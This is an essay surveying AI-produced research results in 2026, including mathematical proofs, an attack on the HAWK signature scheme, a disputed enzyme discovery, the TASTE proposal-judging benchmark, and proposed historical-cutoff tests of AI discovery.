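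One of the results is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns large sets of constraints that each link two variables, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. The conjecture states that it is NP-hard to tell whether almost all the constraints can hold together or almost none can, even when one of the two is guaranteed to be true. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for solving it would give an efficient method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly better approximations than the standard ones are NP-hard to find.

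Experts were still making progress on the problem. When rumours of the AI proof spread in September, three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*, 2026).

Aaronson quotes a first reaction from Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years. She describes the proof's code, a redundant way of writing information, as strange, recursive and unlike those researchers had used for such proofs, and she thought a proof with a more natural code might exist. The unfamiliar code is better evidence of originality than the zeta bound, which combined existing papers, though an expert's first reading cannot establish that every ingredient was new. Moshkovitz found the text almost impossible to read without AI help, and Aaronson wrote the day after the release that almost none of the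 proofs had apparently been understood by any person yet. A program had checked this proof in Lean, but some of the others had no Lean version, and *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that some of those "could have issues".

The same release includes the model's answer to a question that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007. They asked whether a quantum computer can carry out any operation efficiently if it can consult a suitable black box of classical answers. The model proved that it can, although most experts had expected the opposite. A model that only repeated the most common expert opinion would have repeated this shared error, but a proof can be correct even when most experts doubt its conclusion.

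Two later results were checked in similar ways, but less information is available about how the model found them. On 26 October, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. This conjecture implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The Kakeya conjecture concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle, and people had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025. OpenAI's model found the proof on 18 October, and a Lean version followed the next day. OpenAI calls the manuscripts in this release raw research data and has asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

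In November, an OpenAI model disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. Huiberts explains the background in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. Hirsch had asked whether someone walking along the edges of a shape with *n* sides in *d* dimensions can always get from one corner to any other in at most *n* − *d* steps. A cube has six sides in three dimensions, so the limit is three steps, which is the distance between opposite corners. In 2010, Francisco Santos found a shape that needs 5 per cent more steps than Hirsch's limit. Researchers then disagreed about whether some polynomial in *n* and *d* would always be enough, and the model proved that none is. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not disclose the compute, the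 prompt or the amount of human guidance.

All four of these results reach the super-strong grade for their problems, but they do not show how often the model fails. The three-hour average covers only results that OpenAI released, so it leaves out problems the model could not solve. If the model solved one problem in ten and spent as long on the failures, each success would have taken 30 hours in total. OpenAI also published statistics on attempted problems, which make it possible to correct for this. Even so, mathematicians now report AI results across their whole subject. Kalai (2026) writes in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that many of these results concern questions he had posed or studied himself.

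### An attack on a signature scheme

Cryptography also offers clear tests, because an attack either reduces the work needed to break a scheme or it doesn't. HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures, had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Halving the strength of a key that takes 2¹²⁸ operations to break reduces the work to 2⁶⁴ operations, about 18 billion billion times fewer.

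The attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 of usage. According to Noam Brown's lecture slides, typical spending on tests for dangerous abilities is under $100, about a thousandth of that at most, so such a test would have stopped far too early to find the attack. HAWK's designers, who had the most reason to look for a mistake in the attack, withdrew the scheme the next day. The model and the researcher did better than all the reviewers, so this result also meets the super-strong grade, although two years of review is a much weaker comparison than the long history of the Riemann hypothesis.

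### A disputed discovery in biology

In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. The search took nearly 20,000 agent-hours, or more than two years of continuous work for one agent. A computer can confirm that the DNA sequences exist, but finding out what the enzymes do requires laboratory work. Their function was still unknown in early October.

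Whether the discovery was new is also in dispute. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN in October that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had told *The New York Times* in September that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team could not access them.

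If Anthropic is right, the agents may have found the system independently. But if the Copenhagen team had already found it, even an independent discovery would only match the best people on this problem. Cunningham's grades compare an AI system with what people can do, and published papers are an incomplete record of that. The same problem could arise in mathematics, but an unpublished proof of a famous conjecture is much less likely to exist than an unpublished finding from a DNA database.

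### Choosing between research proposals

Researchers often have to judge which idea is worth pursuing long before they can check the result. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested this judgement by asking models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals, for 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for people. Random choices would match at least 55 of the 92 labels, or 60 per cent, about 4 per cent of the time. Because the 60 per cent was the best score among several models, it is weak evidence that any of them beat chance.

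Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November. Two scored near chance, and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. So AI made no visible progress on this test during the period in which it solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

The contrast fits a prediction by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, that the methods behind the Riemann proof will make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Developers cannot easily reward a model in training for judging proposals well, and the model cannot test its choice while it reasons.

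TASTE could not have shown superhuman judgement, though, because its answer key consists of experts' opinions. A better key would record which proposals led to useful results, but that takes years and depends on which proposals get funded. The mathematical results also required some judgement about which approaches to pursue, but the model could try an approach and abandon it with little loss, which a research group with one budget and one year cannot do.

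### Separating the causes of success

None of these cases shows how much of the success came from inference compute. Each system combined several ingredients, and nobody has published the comparisons that would separate them:

| Ingredient | Its part in the cases | A comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on human text | Gave the models their knowledge of mathematics, cryptography and biology | Train the same model without the most relevant papers |
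| Reinforcement learning | Probably taught the models to reason at length and use tools | Give the base model the same problem and budget |
| Tools | Numerical checks, scripts and database searches | Repeat the run without them |
| Verifiers | Subagents' reviews and Lean | Withhold all feedback until the final answer |
| Inference compute | From a few hours of Pro thinking to 60 hours or more | Run the same model at a tenth of the budget and at ten times the budget |
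| People | From encouragement to mathematical direction | Use one fixed prompt and no later messages |

Even with all these comparisons, we could not divide the credit for a result among its ingredients in shares that add up to 100 per cent, because a result can depend entirely on more than one of them. If a proof needs both a particular paper and a million tokens of reasoning, removing either one would prevent the proof.

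OpenAI's average result in October used as much compute as a few hours of a product that individuals could buy. People could have used that much compute, and far more, on earlier models, but those models did not produce hundreds of such proofs. This suggests that inference compute alone could not have replaced the training that made the newer models better. The inference compute may also have been necessary, since the same models might have solved few of these problems if they had answered immediately.

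The Riemann work is harder to interpret. Between August and November, Claude may have improved, Alpöge took over directing the work from Sumner, and OpenAI published related results. Any of these changes could explain why the November attempt succeeded.

### Training only on text from before a discovery

A cleaner test would give a model only what people knew by some past date and ask it to make a discovery that people made later. Researchers would know the correct answer in advance, and they could repeat the test with different inference budgets. *The Free Press Journal* reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, had proposed a version with a cutoff of 1911. The model would have to derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

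By 1911, many of the ingredients existed. Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity is locally indistinguishable from acceleration. Mathematicians had developed the geometry of curved spaces and the calculus that the theory needed. Astronomers also knew that Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory could explain. General relativity predicts an extra turn, in radians per orbit, of

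6π*GM* / (*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²))

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the Sun's mass, *c* the speed of light, *a* half the length of the orbit and *e* a measure of how far the orbit departs from a circle. For Mercury, this gives 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ radians per orbit. Over the 415 orbits in a century, it adds up to 43 arcseconds. A model could therefore check a candidate theory against a number in its own training data, without any new observation.

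A model's prediction of how much the Sun bends passing starlight would also help to distinguish discovery from imitation. Einstein calculated 0.83 arcseconds in a 1911 paper, but general relativity gives about twice that. The larger figure would suggest that the model had derived the theory rather than repeated the best human source.

The test could also separate the effects of some of the ingredients in the table. Researchers could compare immediate answers with long chains of thought from the same base model, then train a copy with reinforcement learning on problems that people had solved by 1911 and repeat the comparison. If only the trained copy succeeded, longer reasoning about human text would not have been enough.

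Keeping later knowledge out would be difficult. Old books can have modern introductions or wrong dates, and a modern model used to clean the text or write training examples could introduce later knowledge. The question could also reveal part of the answer. For example, asking for a theory in which matter curves space and time would supply the central idea of general relativity. Asking about the unexplained part of Mercury's motion would avoid this problem.

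The supply of old text is another obstacle. Researchers at the University of Zurich have built Ranke-4B, a family of historical models with 4 billion parameters each and cutoffs from 1913 to 1946. They trained each model on about 80 billion tokens, which by the usual formula takes about 1.9 × 10²¹ operations, roughly one five-thousandth of the pre-training compute of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Epoch AI estimated that inference compute could make up for only a tenfold cut in training compute on most language tasks. If a model of this size failed to derive general relativity, that would therefore be weak evidence about what longer reasoning can do in a stronger one.

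A more practical experiment would test a model on many smaller discoveries from the years just after the cutoff, such as chemical reactions or short theorems. Researchers could then measure how the share it rediscovers changes with its inference budget, instead of relying on one famous case that it will most likely fail.
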